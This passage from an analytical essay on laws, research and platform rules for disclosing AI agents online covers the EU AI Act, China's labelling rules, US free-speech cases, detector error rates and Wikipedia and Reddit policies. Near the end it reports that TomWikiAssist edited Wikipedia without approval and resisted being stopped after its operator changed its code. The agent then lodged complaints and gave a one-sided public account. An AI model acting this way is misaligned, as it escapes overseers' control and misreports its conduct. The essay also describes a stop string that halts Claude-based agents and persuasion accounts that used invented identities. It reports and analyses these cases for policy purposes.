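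The Commission also says that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This goes well beyond Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are dealing with an AI system. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) repeats the requirement as a firm obligation, but the Commission's guidelines are non-binding and cannot add a duty to the Act. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but did not name its user would have a good defence against a fine.

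#### The exception for obvious AI

Providers do not have to disclose an AI that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This standard is a version of the average consumer in EU consumer law. The provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its target audience, and then what an average member of that group would notice. The Commission would limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and it rules the exception out where children or other vulnerable people among the general public may not recognise the AI.

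A code review chatbot available only to professional developers can qualify, because its users have no reason to expect a human. An agent that posts on GitHub is different. Most maintainers would probably recognise it, but anyone can read the thread, and students and beginners also contribute to such projects. It doesn't help the provider that many people now know agents exist, because they may still fail to recognise one.

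Systems that exist solely for scientific research are also excluded. The Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one, which a disclosure notice would invalidate. A European university that repeated the Reddit persuasion experiment could try to rely on this exclusion, though data protection law and research ethics would still apply. AI agents used by police are exempt when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them to investigate crime undercover.

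#### Text on matters of public interest

If a bus company runs an agent that posts daily on a public forum about the council's cuts, it must disclose that the posts are AI-generated, because the company is a deployer and politics and public services are matters of public interest. This applies even though the posts contain opinions as well as facts. An AI-written fantasy novel or a message to a small private group would not need the disclosure.

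The company could omit the label if a person reviewed the text or an editor controlled it, provided that someone also held editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must cover the substance of the text, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. Correcting spelling does not count, nor does review by another AI system. If the AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. The name or job title of whoever is responsible should also be easy to find, along with contact details.

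An agent that publishes without anyone approving its posts can't meet these conditions. The exception therefore treats people who publish AI-generated text differently from agents, even when the words are identical. One reason for this is that readers can complain to an editor who is responsible for the text. But it also means that an accurate post from the bus company's agent needs a label, while a version with a mistake that a careful editor missed does not.

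### A hobbyist's agent

Suppose a retired engineer in Ghent gives an agent its own forum account and tells it to argue for more cycle lanes. Nobody reads the posts before they appear, the engineer earns nothing from them, and the agent never says it is an AI.

The engineer is probably not a deployer. According to William Fry, the May draft would have denied the personal exemption to someone who shared a deepfake of a local politician to criticise their decisions, because the video might influence public debate. The final guidelines are more lenient and exempt deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. A written argument about cycle lanes has at least as good a claim to the exemption. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* withdraws the exemption from people who regularly gain an economic benefit, so the engineer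 could become a deployer if the agent began to earn advertising money.

The forum isn't a deployer either, because it only hosts what others post. The Commission encourages such services to preserve labels that providers and deployers have added, but does not hold them responsible for missing labels. The largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The measures it lists include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, but that provision does not mention text.

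That leaves the provider, and who that is depends on how the engineer obtained the agent. If it is a finished product such as OpenAI's Dots, the company selling it is the provider. The engineer's personal exemption doesn't cover the company, which must still design the product to tell other forum users that it is an AI.

The answer is much less clear if the engineer downloads free agent software such as OpenClaw and connects it to a commercial model. A company that supplies only the model has no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to build in measures that help others comply. Article 50 applies to free and open-source AI systems but not to their components, and OpenClaw could count as either. It produces nothing until someone connects a model, which suggests it is a component. But its makers offer it as an assistant that people can set up and use at home, so a regulator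 might reasonably call it a system.

Even if it is a system, its makers may not be providers. The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away agent software to attract customers meets that condition more easily than volunteers who publish code in their spare time. A regulator could still argue that the volunteers had put the system into service, but that would be harder to show.

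The engineer might then be the provider. The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals, and supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service. The Commission's example is an organisation that builds a chatbot in-house. The personal exemption covers only deployers' obligations, so someone who assembles an agent from free parts could have a duty that a subscriber to a finished agent does not. This reading of the text is plausible, but the result is odd, and none of the Commission's examples involves a private person in this position.

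The engineer could also edit the instructions of a product that identifies itself as an AI so that it no longer does. The original provider is responsible for the system as supplied. A company that modifies a system, for instance by training it on new data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, but changing a few lines in a text file may not count as such a modification. If it doesn't, nobody has broken Article 50 when the agent talks to people without disclosing that it is an AI.

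An amendment could settle this by requiring anyone who lets an agent talk to strangers to keep its disclosure switched on, whether or not they act professionally. The engineer could comply easily, but an authority would still have to find out who was running the account.

### China's labelling rules

China puts duties on platforms and users, the two parties that Article 50 leaves out. The Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 September. Companies that offer AI generation services must add visible labels to content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and users must declare AI-generated content they publish.

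A platform's label depends on the evidence that the content is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If there is no such metadata but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. A user can ask an AI company for output without a visible label, but the company must first explain that the user is responsible for labeling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

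The engineer's agent would have no personal exemption in China. The engineer, as the person publishing the posts, would have to declare them as AI-generated, and the forum would have to look for signs of AI if the engineer did not. The rules leave penalties to other laws.

China's labeling rules still apply to content rather than agents. A label tells readers that AI produced a post, but not whether a person chose to publish it. Someone who asks a chatbot for one paragraph and someone who leaves an agent running for a month would get the same label. Because the rules include a category for suspected AI content, platforms may also wrongly label work that people wrote entirely themselves. Users in China generally have to register with platforms under their real names, and the authorities can already connect most accounts to a person.

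### Compelled speech in the United States

American courts are wary of laws that compel speech, for much the same reason they distrust laws that silence people. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state may compel advertisers to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

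The Court limited that exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which concerned California's rules for pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court thought *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was not about the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. Unlicensed centres had to say that they had no licence. Although this was a plain fact about the centres themselves, the Court found the rule probably unconstitutional, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and a two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

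SB 1001's rule on sales looks fairly safe under these decisions. "This account is automated" is a short factual statement about the speaker, and the law applies only to someone who intends to deceive. The rule on elections is harder to defend, because *Zauderer* concerned advertising and political speech usually gets stronger protection. But the Court has upheld requirements that election advertisements identify who paid for them, and those disclosures reveal more than an AI label does.

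AB 410 would have applied far beyond sales and elections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that requiring harmless bots to disclose themselves served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called both points debatable, replying that the bill applied regardless of what a bot talked about and that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine whenever they might reasonably mistake it for a person. The committee also drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody*, but conceded that a bot carefully tuned to one person's message might be protected by that person's free speech rights.

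As precedent, the committee quoted a 2018 decision by a federal appeals court in New York, which observed that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. That decision does not bind courts in California. The committee also cited *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), from the appeals court that does cover California, for the principle that forcing people to speak raises the same concern as forcing them to stay silent. But in that case the court sided with X against a state law that made social networks report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech. Courts can therefore apply a demanding test to a law even if it is called a disclosure rule.

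*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) gives the committee better support. The Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. It added in a footnote that the state could still require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A duty to say "I am an AI agent" resembles that narrower requirement, because it tells listeners what kind of speaker they are dealing with and does not change the rest of the message. But the footnote was about fundraising, so it does not settle whether such a duty would be constitutional in political debate.

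A law requiring a badge on the account's profile would be easier to defend than one requiring a sentence in every post, because the sentence could take up much of a short message. After *NIFLA*, a state would also need evidence of actual harm. It could cite the Reddit accounts that posed as a counsellor and a rape victim, but it would find it harder to justify requiring disclosure from an agent that posts river levels.

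### Anonymous speakers

Disclosure laws can also conflict with the right to speak anonymously. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature. The Court said that authors may have good reasons to hide their identity, such as fear of retaliation, and that leaving out a name is an editorial choice like any other.

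An AI label does not name anybody, so it would not have led Shambaugh to Rathbun's operator. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo accept that disclosure itself does not unmask anyone, but they argue that enforcement might. Suppose a woman criticises her employer from an anonymous account, and the authorities accuse the account of being an undeclared bot. The simplest way for her to prove that she writes the posts herself is to reveal who she is.

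Lamo and Calo also object to disclosure laws, which they think fit poorly with the harms legislators want to prevent and give private companies and other governments a framework for censorship. For example, once every bot carries a label, a platform can hide all labelled accounts with a single setting. They value bots as a new medium that can entertain, inform and criticise, and prefer rules that target particular harms.

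The danger of unmasking depends on who bears the burden of proof. A law could require the authorities to show that an account is automated before anyone has to respond, and they could often do so from its behaviour. Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity would be good evidence. A court could also let the accused show that they are human without giving their name publicly. These safeguards would protect most people, but they would make the law harder to enforce against an agent that posts only a few times a day. Lamo and Calo were writing when bots were much easier to recognise. Fluent agents make disclosure more useful to readers but also make false accusations against people more likely.

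The philosophers Bartek Chomanski and Lode Lauwaert (2025) object to mandatory disclosure because governments could abuse it. An official who disliked a critical account could demand proof that a human ran it, or could fine the critic's agents for missing labels while ignoring unlabelled agents that praised the government. A ruling party could also claim that its opponents' support came from bots and cite the disclosure law as its reason to investigate. The European exemption for undercover police agents adds to the concern, since the state could use unlabelled agents when its citizens could not.

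One way to reduce the risk that officials misuse a disclosure law is to limit what they can do under it. Article 50(1) mostly does this by placing the duty on the company that sells a finished agent. An inspector can buy the product and test whether it identifies itself, without asking who wrote any particular post. A law that made each speaker prove they are human would give officials far more power over individuals. A weaker reply to the worry about misuse is that officials can also misuse laws against fraud and harassment, which few people would abolish. This is only partly convincing, because fraud requires a victim and a loss, and an unlabelled post about politics may have neither.

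The same distinction counts against the Commission's view that an agent must also disclose whom it acts for. That requirement is reasonable in a private contract negotiation, because the other side needs to know whom it would be dealing with. But if it applied to public argument, McIntyre would have had to put her name on her leaflet about a school tax if an agent had handed it out for her.

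## What labels and detectors achieve

People who call for AI labels want them to tell readers that a machine wrote a post, to make AI messages less persuasive, or to let people avoid AI posts. A label can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. An operator who wants an agent to pass as a person won't label it, so platforms also have to find undeclared agents, and they will sometimes flag people by mistake.

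### Persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the message raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. About 95% of those who saw the label believed it, so participants hadn't overlooked it.

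The study's design may have weakened the label's effect. Calling the model an expert partly endorses it, and the messages relied on evidence, which readers can weigh without knowing who assembled it. Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI labels. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But people can rate an argument poorly and still be persuaded by it.

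*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels with 2,610 participants, who each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but it did not reliably make users less sure that they had been right or more willing to repair the relationship.

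Disclosing the purpose of a conversation works better than labeling the speaker as an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw its instructions, including the order to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because participants could already tell they were talking to an AI. Even in the group without a label, at least 98% knew.

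On a forum, a label on an agent's post could surprise readers, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't cover that setting. For posts that argue from facts, Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest the surprise would make little difference. It should matter more for invented testimony, such as that of the Zurich account that posed as a domestic violence counsellor, because the label would show that the claim was false. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested it. A rule aimed at persuasion would work better if it made campaigners disclose what they are campaigning for, and there is no obvious reason to exempt human campaigners.

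### Trust

Labels are better at informing people, at least about images. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with images that AI had made or altered, and asked whether the events had happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the labelled images by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 9 points on a 100-point scale. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found a drop of 0.14 standard deviations in an American experiment with the same wording.

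People often worry that labelling some posts makes the rest look human. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen labels rated unlabelled images as more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was clearer for real photographs, where more belief is desirable, than for unlabelled AI images, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to settle the matter, and participants judged whether events had happened, not whether a human wrote the post.

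Readers can also mistake a label about a post's origin for a judgment of its accuracy. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people true and false science posts. The AI label made the true posts seem less credible, and according to The Debrief, it could make the false ones seem more credible.

Disclosure also makes people trust honest operators less. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. The effect may depend on context. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which an AI label reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. A forum with a few declared agents among its members is such a mix, so the agents' operators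 have a reason not to disclose them.

### Avoidance

People engage less with posts that carry an AI label. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes two experiments by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer in which almost 700 participants saw identical posts under different labels. For posts that appealed to emotion, an "AI-generated" label cut emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points. The drop was 27 points for informative posts. Both drops were smaller when the label described the post as only AI-enhanced.

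The effect looks much smaller outside the laboratory. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) combined eight experiments with data from TikTok after it began requiring disclosure. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* reports that the data covered 1.1 million posts, and *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, from a public relations agency, puts the loss at 7% to 8% of likes. One likely reason is that people notice the label more in an experiment. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's figures, only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Carney and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to a weaker bond with the creator, so an agent that posts river levels might lose very little.

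Someone who declines to like a post has already seen it, so fewer likes don't mean that people are avoiding AI posts. To avoid them, people need a filter, and TikTok is testing controls over how much AI content appears in a feed. A filter can only catch posts that somebody has labelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Searches on subjects such as war and elections turned up 43 deepfakes, and only 14 had a platform label, so a user who filtered out labelled posts would still have seen the other 29.

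### Finding undeclared agents

The simplest method is to ask creators to disclose AI use, and Instagram now lets them label a whole account as AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an August 2025 audit of AI-run accounts on TikTok, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%. TikTok itself had labelled 1%.

A platform can also look for machine-readable marks. Many AI tools record their origin in a file's metadata or add an invisible watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, and 15 of the files carried a detectable mark. They uploaded the files in 59 posts across the four platforms, which labelled 36 of the posts (61%). Instagram labelled 82% and X 41%. When the researchers downloaded the posts again, most of the marks were gone, so the next platform to receive such a file would have fewer marks to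 detect. A forum comment has no file to hold metadata. Developers can hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, but platforms depend on them choosing to do so.

Text classifiers estimate from the wording alone whether AI wrote a passage, and their error rates vary widely. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was an error. The false-positive rate, or share of human texts wrongly flagged, was 0.0% for Binoculars, 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 88% for RADAR and 100% for a detector that only measures how predictable the words are. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. A platform also needs to know how much AI text a detector catches, since one that never flagged anything would have a false-positive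 rate of zero.

Commercial detectors do better on purely human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI raised Pangram's rate much more than GPTZero's, which rose only modestly. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither tool flagged any research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But when an AI polished human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. When software rewrote AI-written abstracts to disguise them, fewer than 4% remained detectable. A platform that relied on these tools could punish people who use AI to tidy their grammar while missing operators who set out to deceive.

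Even a perfect text classifier can't distinguish an agent from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Posts are also short. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) can have a very different rate on passages of 20. It proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when a passage is too short to judge. A platform could instead pool an account's posts to give the classifier more text.

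A visitor's behaviour on a website is more direct evidence that it is an agent. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had people and seven browsing agents book flights, shop and use a forum on a test website. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements were enough to identify all seven agents, whereas bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare caught one. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) suggests that such failures occur because most detectors sort visitors into only humans and bots. Two detectors of that type mistook 34.5% and 39.1% of agents for humans, and adding a separate category for agents eliminated these errors on the same benchmark.

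Those were controlled tests, and detection is harder on live platforms. An agent that posts through a programming interface produces no mouse movements to analyze, though the platform at least knows that software is posting. An assistant like Dots that works through its owner's account leaves a history that mixes human and machine activity. Platforms can also check an account's posting times and how repetitive its actions are, and MJ Rathbun's 59 hours without a break would stand out. But *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that published accuracy figures are often inflated, because researchers compare bots with randomly chosen users instead of people who post just as often, who are harder to distinguish from bots.

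User reports can help, but crowds also make mistakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) found that a Reddit community that guesses whether images and videos are real called 55 of 166 real posts AI-generated and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated posts. Practice seems to help with text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made one error between them on 300 articles. A platform could have such people review difficult cases but would struggle to find enough of them to check every post.

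### Errors that fall on particular writers

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes the best-known example, a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as AI, while detectors rarely flagged native speakers' writing. The problem has persisted in later tools. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen detectors in which essays by learners of English were more often labelled as AI.

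Detectors can avoid this bias. Binoculars flagged almost none of the non-native speakers' manuscripts in Park and colleagues' study. The study's data also don't fully fit the usual explanation, that detectors flag learners because they write simpler and more predictable English. After native speakers edited the manuscripts, the share flagged by one detector fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but the share flagged by another rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. A platform therefore can't assume that detectors won't wrongly flag fluent writers, or that a detector's overall error rate applies to its own users.

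Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran an AI-text detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. The detector flagged shorter posts more often, so they repeated the test on passages of exactly 300 words, and the gap widened slightly, to 1.7% against 1.2%. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, and their detector dates from 2019, so the result is better evidence that such gaps exist than of their size today.

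### A million accounts

How much harm these errors do depends heavily on how many agents there are to find. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 5% are agents, and a detector that catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of humans. All these numbers are invented. The detector flags 47,500 of the 50,000 agents and 19,000 of the 950,000 humans, so about 29% of the flagged accounts belong to people. If agents are rarer, the same detector does much worse:

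| Agents among a million accounts | Agents flagged | Humans flagged | Human share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (20%) | 190,000 | 16,000 | 8% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 47,500 | 19,000 | 29% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 19,800 | 68% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 950 | 19,980 | 95% |

The number of people wrongly flagged hardly changes, because nearly all accounts belong to people in every row except the top one. If 5% of accounts are agents, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000 to keep people to 1% of flagged accounts. If 0.1% are agents, it would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

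A platform can reduce the share of flagged accounts that are human by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. If 20,000 accounts post through the night and half of them are agents, the detector flags 9,500 agents and 200 people, so about 2% of the flagged accounts are human. This assumes the detector is as accurate for insomniacs and shift workers as for everyone else, which may not be true if it relies on posting times.

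Another option is to require two detectors to agree. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two text detectors on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022 and found that their false positives were essentially independent. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would clear all but 380 of the 19,000 people wrongly flagged by the first and still flag about 45,000 agents. But with only 1,000 agents on the platform, people would still make up about 31% of the accounts that both detectors flagged.

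The mistakes may also fall mostly on a minority. Suppose a tenth of the human users write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 11% of them but 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, but these second-language writers make up 55% of the people wrongly flagged.

Automatic bans are hard to defend on these numbers. The platform bans two people for every five agents when 5% of accounts are agents, and 21 people for every agent when 0.1% are. A banned person can lose years of contacts and posts, while the operator of a banned agent may only have to open another account.

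A mistaken automatic label does less damage and is easier to undo, but it still makes a false statement about a person, who could lose trust and readers. A platform can limit that harm by letting people challenge labels, though dishonest operators can then challenge correct ones too. YouTube lets creators remove labels from its internal detection system, but not those based on more reliable signals, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues. X is testing labels that include the reason for a flag, which Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, expects to make them easier to dispute.

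If the platform asked for proof that a human runs the account, most of the 19,000 people could respond in a few minutes, provided the proof is easy to give and doesn't expose an anonymous writer's name. If 95% of them passed and operators got 10% of the flagged agents through, the platform would restrict 42,750 agents and 950 people, so about 2% of those restricted would be human. With only 1,000 agents on the platform, the same process would restrict 855 agents and 999 people. A platform in that position should start with a restriction it can easily lift, such as a temporary posting limit, and have a person review the case before it bans anyone.

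## How platforms treat agent accounts

A platform that knows an agent runs an account still needs a rule for how to treat it. Few platforms had one when Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, examined 40 popular social media services. They collected policy pages, help pages and official announcements between April and June 2025, and found explicit rules on AI-generated content at 27 of the 40. Twenty-five applied their existing content rules to it. Eighteen required, encouraged or added labels, six limited how users could earn money from AI output, and five restricted posting beyond their ordinary rules. Fourteen controlled the output of their own AI tools, and 17 gave users guidance or some control over how much AI content they saw. Only four put the main points on one policy page.

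All six approaches concern content or the tools that make it, and none covers accounts that no person operates. The survey predates the agents that appeared on public sites in early 2026. Gao and colleagues observe that applying existing rules places responsibility on the user who creates and shares the content. That works when someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a post, but less well when nobody reads a post before it appears.

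Some services now have rules about accounts as well, and it is easy to mistake one kind for the other:

| Service | Rule on AI-generated content | Rule on accounts |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Editors may not use AI to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions | Bots need approval and human supervision |
| Reddit | Each community decides | Permitted automated accounts carry an "App" label, and suspicious accounts may have to show that a person runs them |
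| Instagram and Facebook | Realistic AI images, video and audio need a label | Profiles that feature an AI-generated person need a label, whoever runs them |
| Matplotlib | Contributors must understand and explain their changes | The project may ban autonomous agents |

### Bans

The programming Q&A site Stack Overflow and the review site Yelp both ban AI-generated content. Gao and colleagues quote Stack Overflow's explanation that anyone who wanted an answer from AI could already have asked for one. This reasoning leaves an agent little to do on the site, but it applies equally to a person who pastes in an AI-generated answer. When Stack Overflow tested a banner reminding users of the ban, it found no significant effect on how often people answered. Flags for AI-generated posts fell, though some users may have disguised the text better.

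English Wikipedia adopted a similar ban on 20 March 2026, prohibiting the use of large language models "to generate or rewrite article content" (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The previous guideline had only forbidden editors to generate new articles from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still use AI to copyedit their own writing, and to translate from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough to check the result. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's mention of a discussion among more than 40 editors. Under the guideline, reviewers should not act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model.

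Some open-source projects keep agents away from particular tasks instead. Rathbun's dispute with matplotlib began over one of these tasks. LLVM also reserves its "good first issues" for people who want to learn, and it forbids agents to act in the project's online spaces without human approval. A maintainer could run an agent on an easy fix at any time, so an outside agent that does the job saves the project little and deprives a beginner of a chance to learn. An experienced programmer who took the task would do the same harm. A project could therefore reserve such tasks for newcomers without mentioning AI, but an agent with a new account looks like a newcomer.

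Bans can also exclude people who were not the target. In October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum for sharing free software, barred AI projects. In *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, Zorz (2026) objects that the new rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

### Prior approval

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002 if editors approve them and a person supervises them. One early bot turned census data into short articles about American towns, and a later one removes vandalism. Approval works well for these bots because their makers can say in advance what the bots will do. Editors can't test an agent nearly as thoroughly if it picks its own subjects and writes something new each time.

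The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent that skipped this step. In the first week of March 2026, the account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, and created several new ones. Its article on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, was a competent summary. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as AI-generated. The agent then confirmed that it was built with Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Rathbun. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its sources.

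One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent went silent. Another editor blocked the account. The account had not been approved as a bot, which was enough to justify a block regardless of what it wrote. The Wikipedian adds that it had also broken the older guideline against generating new articles with AI.

Less than a week later, the editor who had imposed the block asked what the agent had been for on the account's talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. The agent replied at length a day later and named the person it said was its operator. An editor posted the stop string again, but it had no effect. The same editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. If so, a person knew about the dispute and made the agent harder to stop.

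The agent then wrote a complaint about the editor's conduct. It alleged that the editor had been uncivil in calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and that the stop string was harassment because it interfered with the agent's part in the discussion. It also called the questions about its operator an attack on a private individual. The block prevented it from filing the complaint on the noticeboard for such disputes, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it. In response, Wikipedia's administrators removed its access to the talk page.

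After Wikipedia blocked it, the agent published its side on Moltbook and on a blog hosted by GitHub. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's objection to being questioned "about whether I was real enough to have made those choices". According to The Wikipedian, the agent called the block fair on its blog but portrayed the editors as hostile and left out its own complaint against one of them.

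Editors blocked TomWikiAssist about two weeks before they adopted the ban on AI-written articles. What it did in March would now break both the ban and the bot policy, but the two rules cover different things. A person who pastes ChatGPT's text into an article breaks the ban but doesn't need approval as a bot. An agent that only repairs broken links still needs that approval, even though the ban doesn't apply because it writes no text.

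The complaint about the stop string deserves more attention than the one about the insult. A string on a public page could stop any Claude-based assistant that reads it, perhaps including one summarising discussions for a blind editor who has broken no rule. Removing talk page access is slower but affects only the one account. The complaint about the operator's identity also has some basis, because the rules have a gap. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal one another's real names, but an agent may give its operator's name without anyone having decided to reveal it, and the name may be wrong. The Wikipedian contacted someone believed to be the operator and had received no reply when the article appeared.

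Wikipedia's editors had been discussing agents since mid-February. Some thought the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was sufficient. Others replied that editors had mainly worried about bots that edit too fast, whereas an agent can work at a person's pace, as TomWikiAssist did. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and hid its location behind home internet connections. A rule requiring agents to be approved gives editors a clear reason to block such accounts but doesn't help detect them.

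A few editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person playing a joke. One replied that this made "no meaningful difference in how we proceed". That was true of the decision to block the account, since someone who pretends to be an unapproved bot is at best wasting volunteers' time. The distinction would matter a great deal if the account had defamed somebody and a court wanted to know who wrote the words.

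### Labels

Reddit comes closer than Meta to a general rule for agents that hold accounts. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an "App" label. Developers can register their accounts to receive the label, which was due to appear on profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

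Reddit continues to remove about 100,000 bot accounts a day, plans to make suspected bots easier to report, and may ask an account that looks automated to confirm that a person is behind it, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Huffman specifically mentioned web agents, which use the site much as a person would but without registering as an app. He expected these checks to be rare, and Social Media Today quoted him as saying that accounts that fail "may be restricted".

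Reddit's sitewide policy does not cover whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing an annoying but real "part of how people will communicate in the future" and left each community to set its own standard. A person may therefore post a chatbot's argument without an "App" label, while an agent that posts the same argument from its own account needs one. The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView fall between these two cases because a researcher reviewed each comment.

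Accounts that mix human and automated activity are also difficult to label. A volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive chores might receive the label even if she writes every comment herself. Huffman acknowledged this and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish these accounts from fully automated ones. An assistant like OpenAI's Dots raises the same problem when it occasionally posts for its owner. Labelling those posts would be more accurate than labelling the whole profile.

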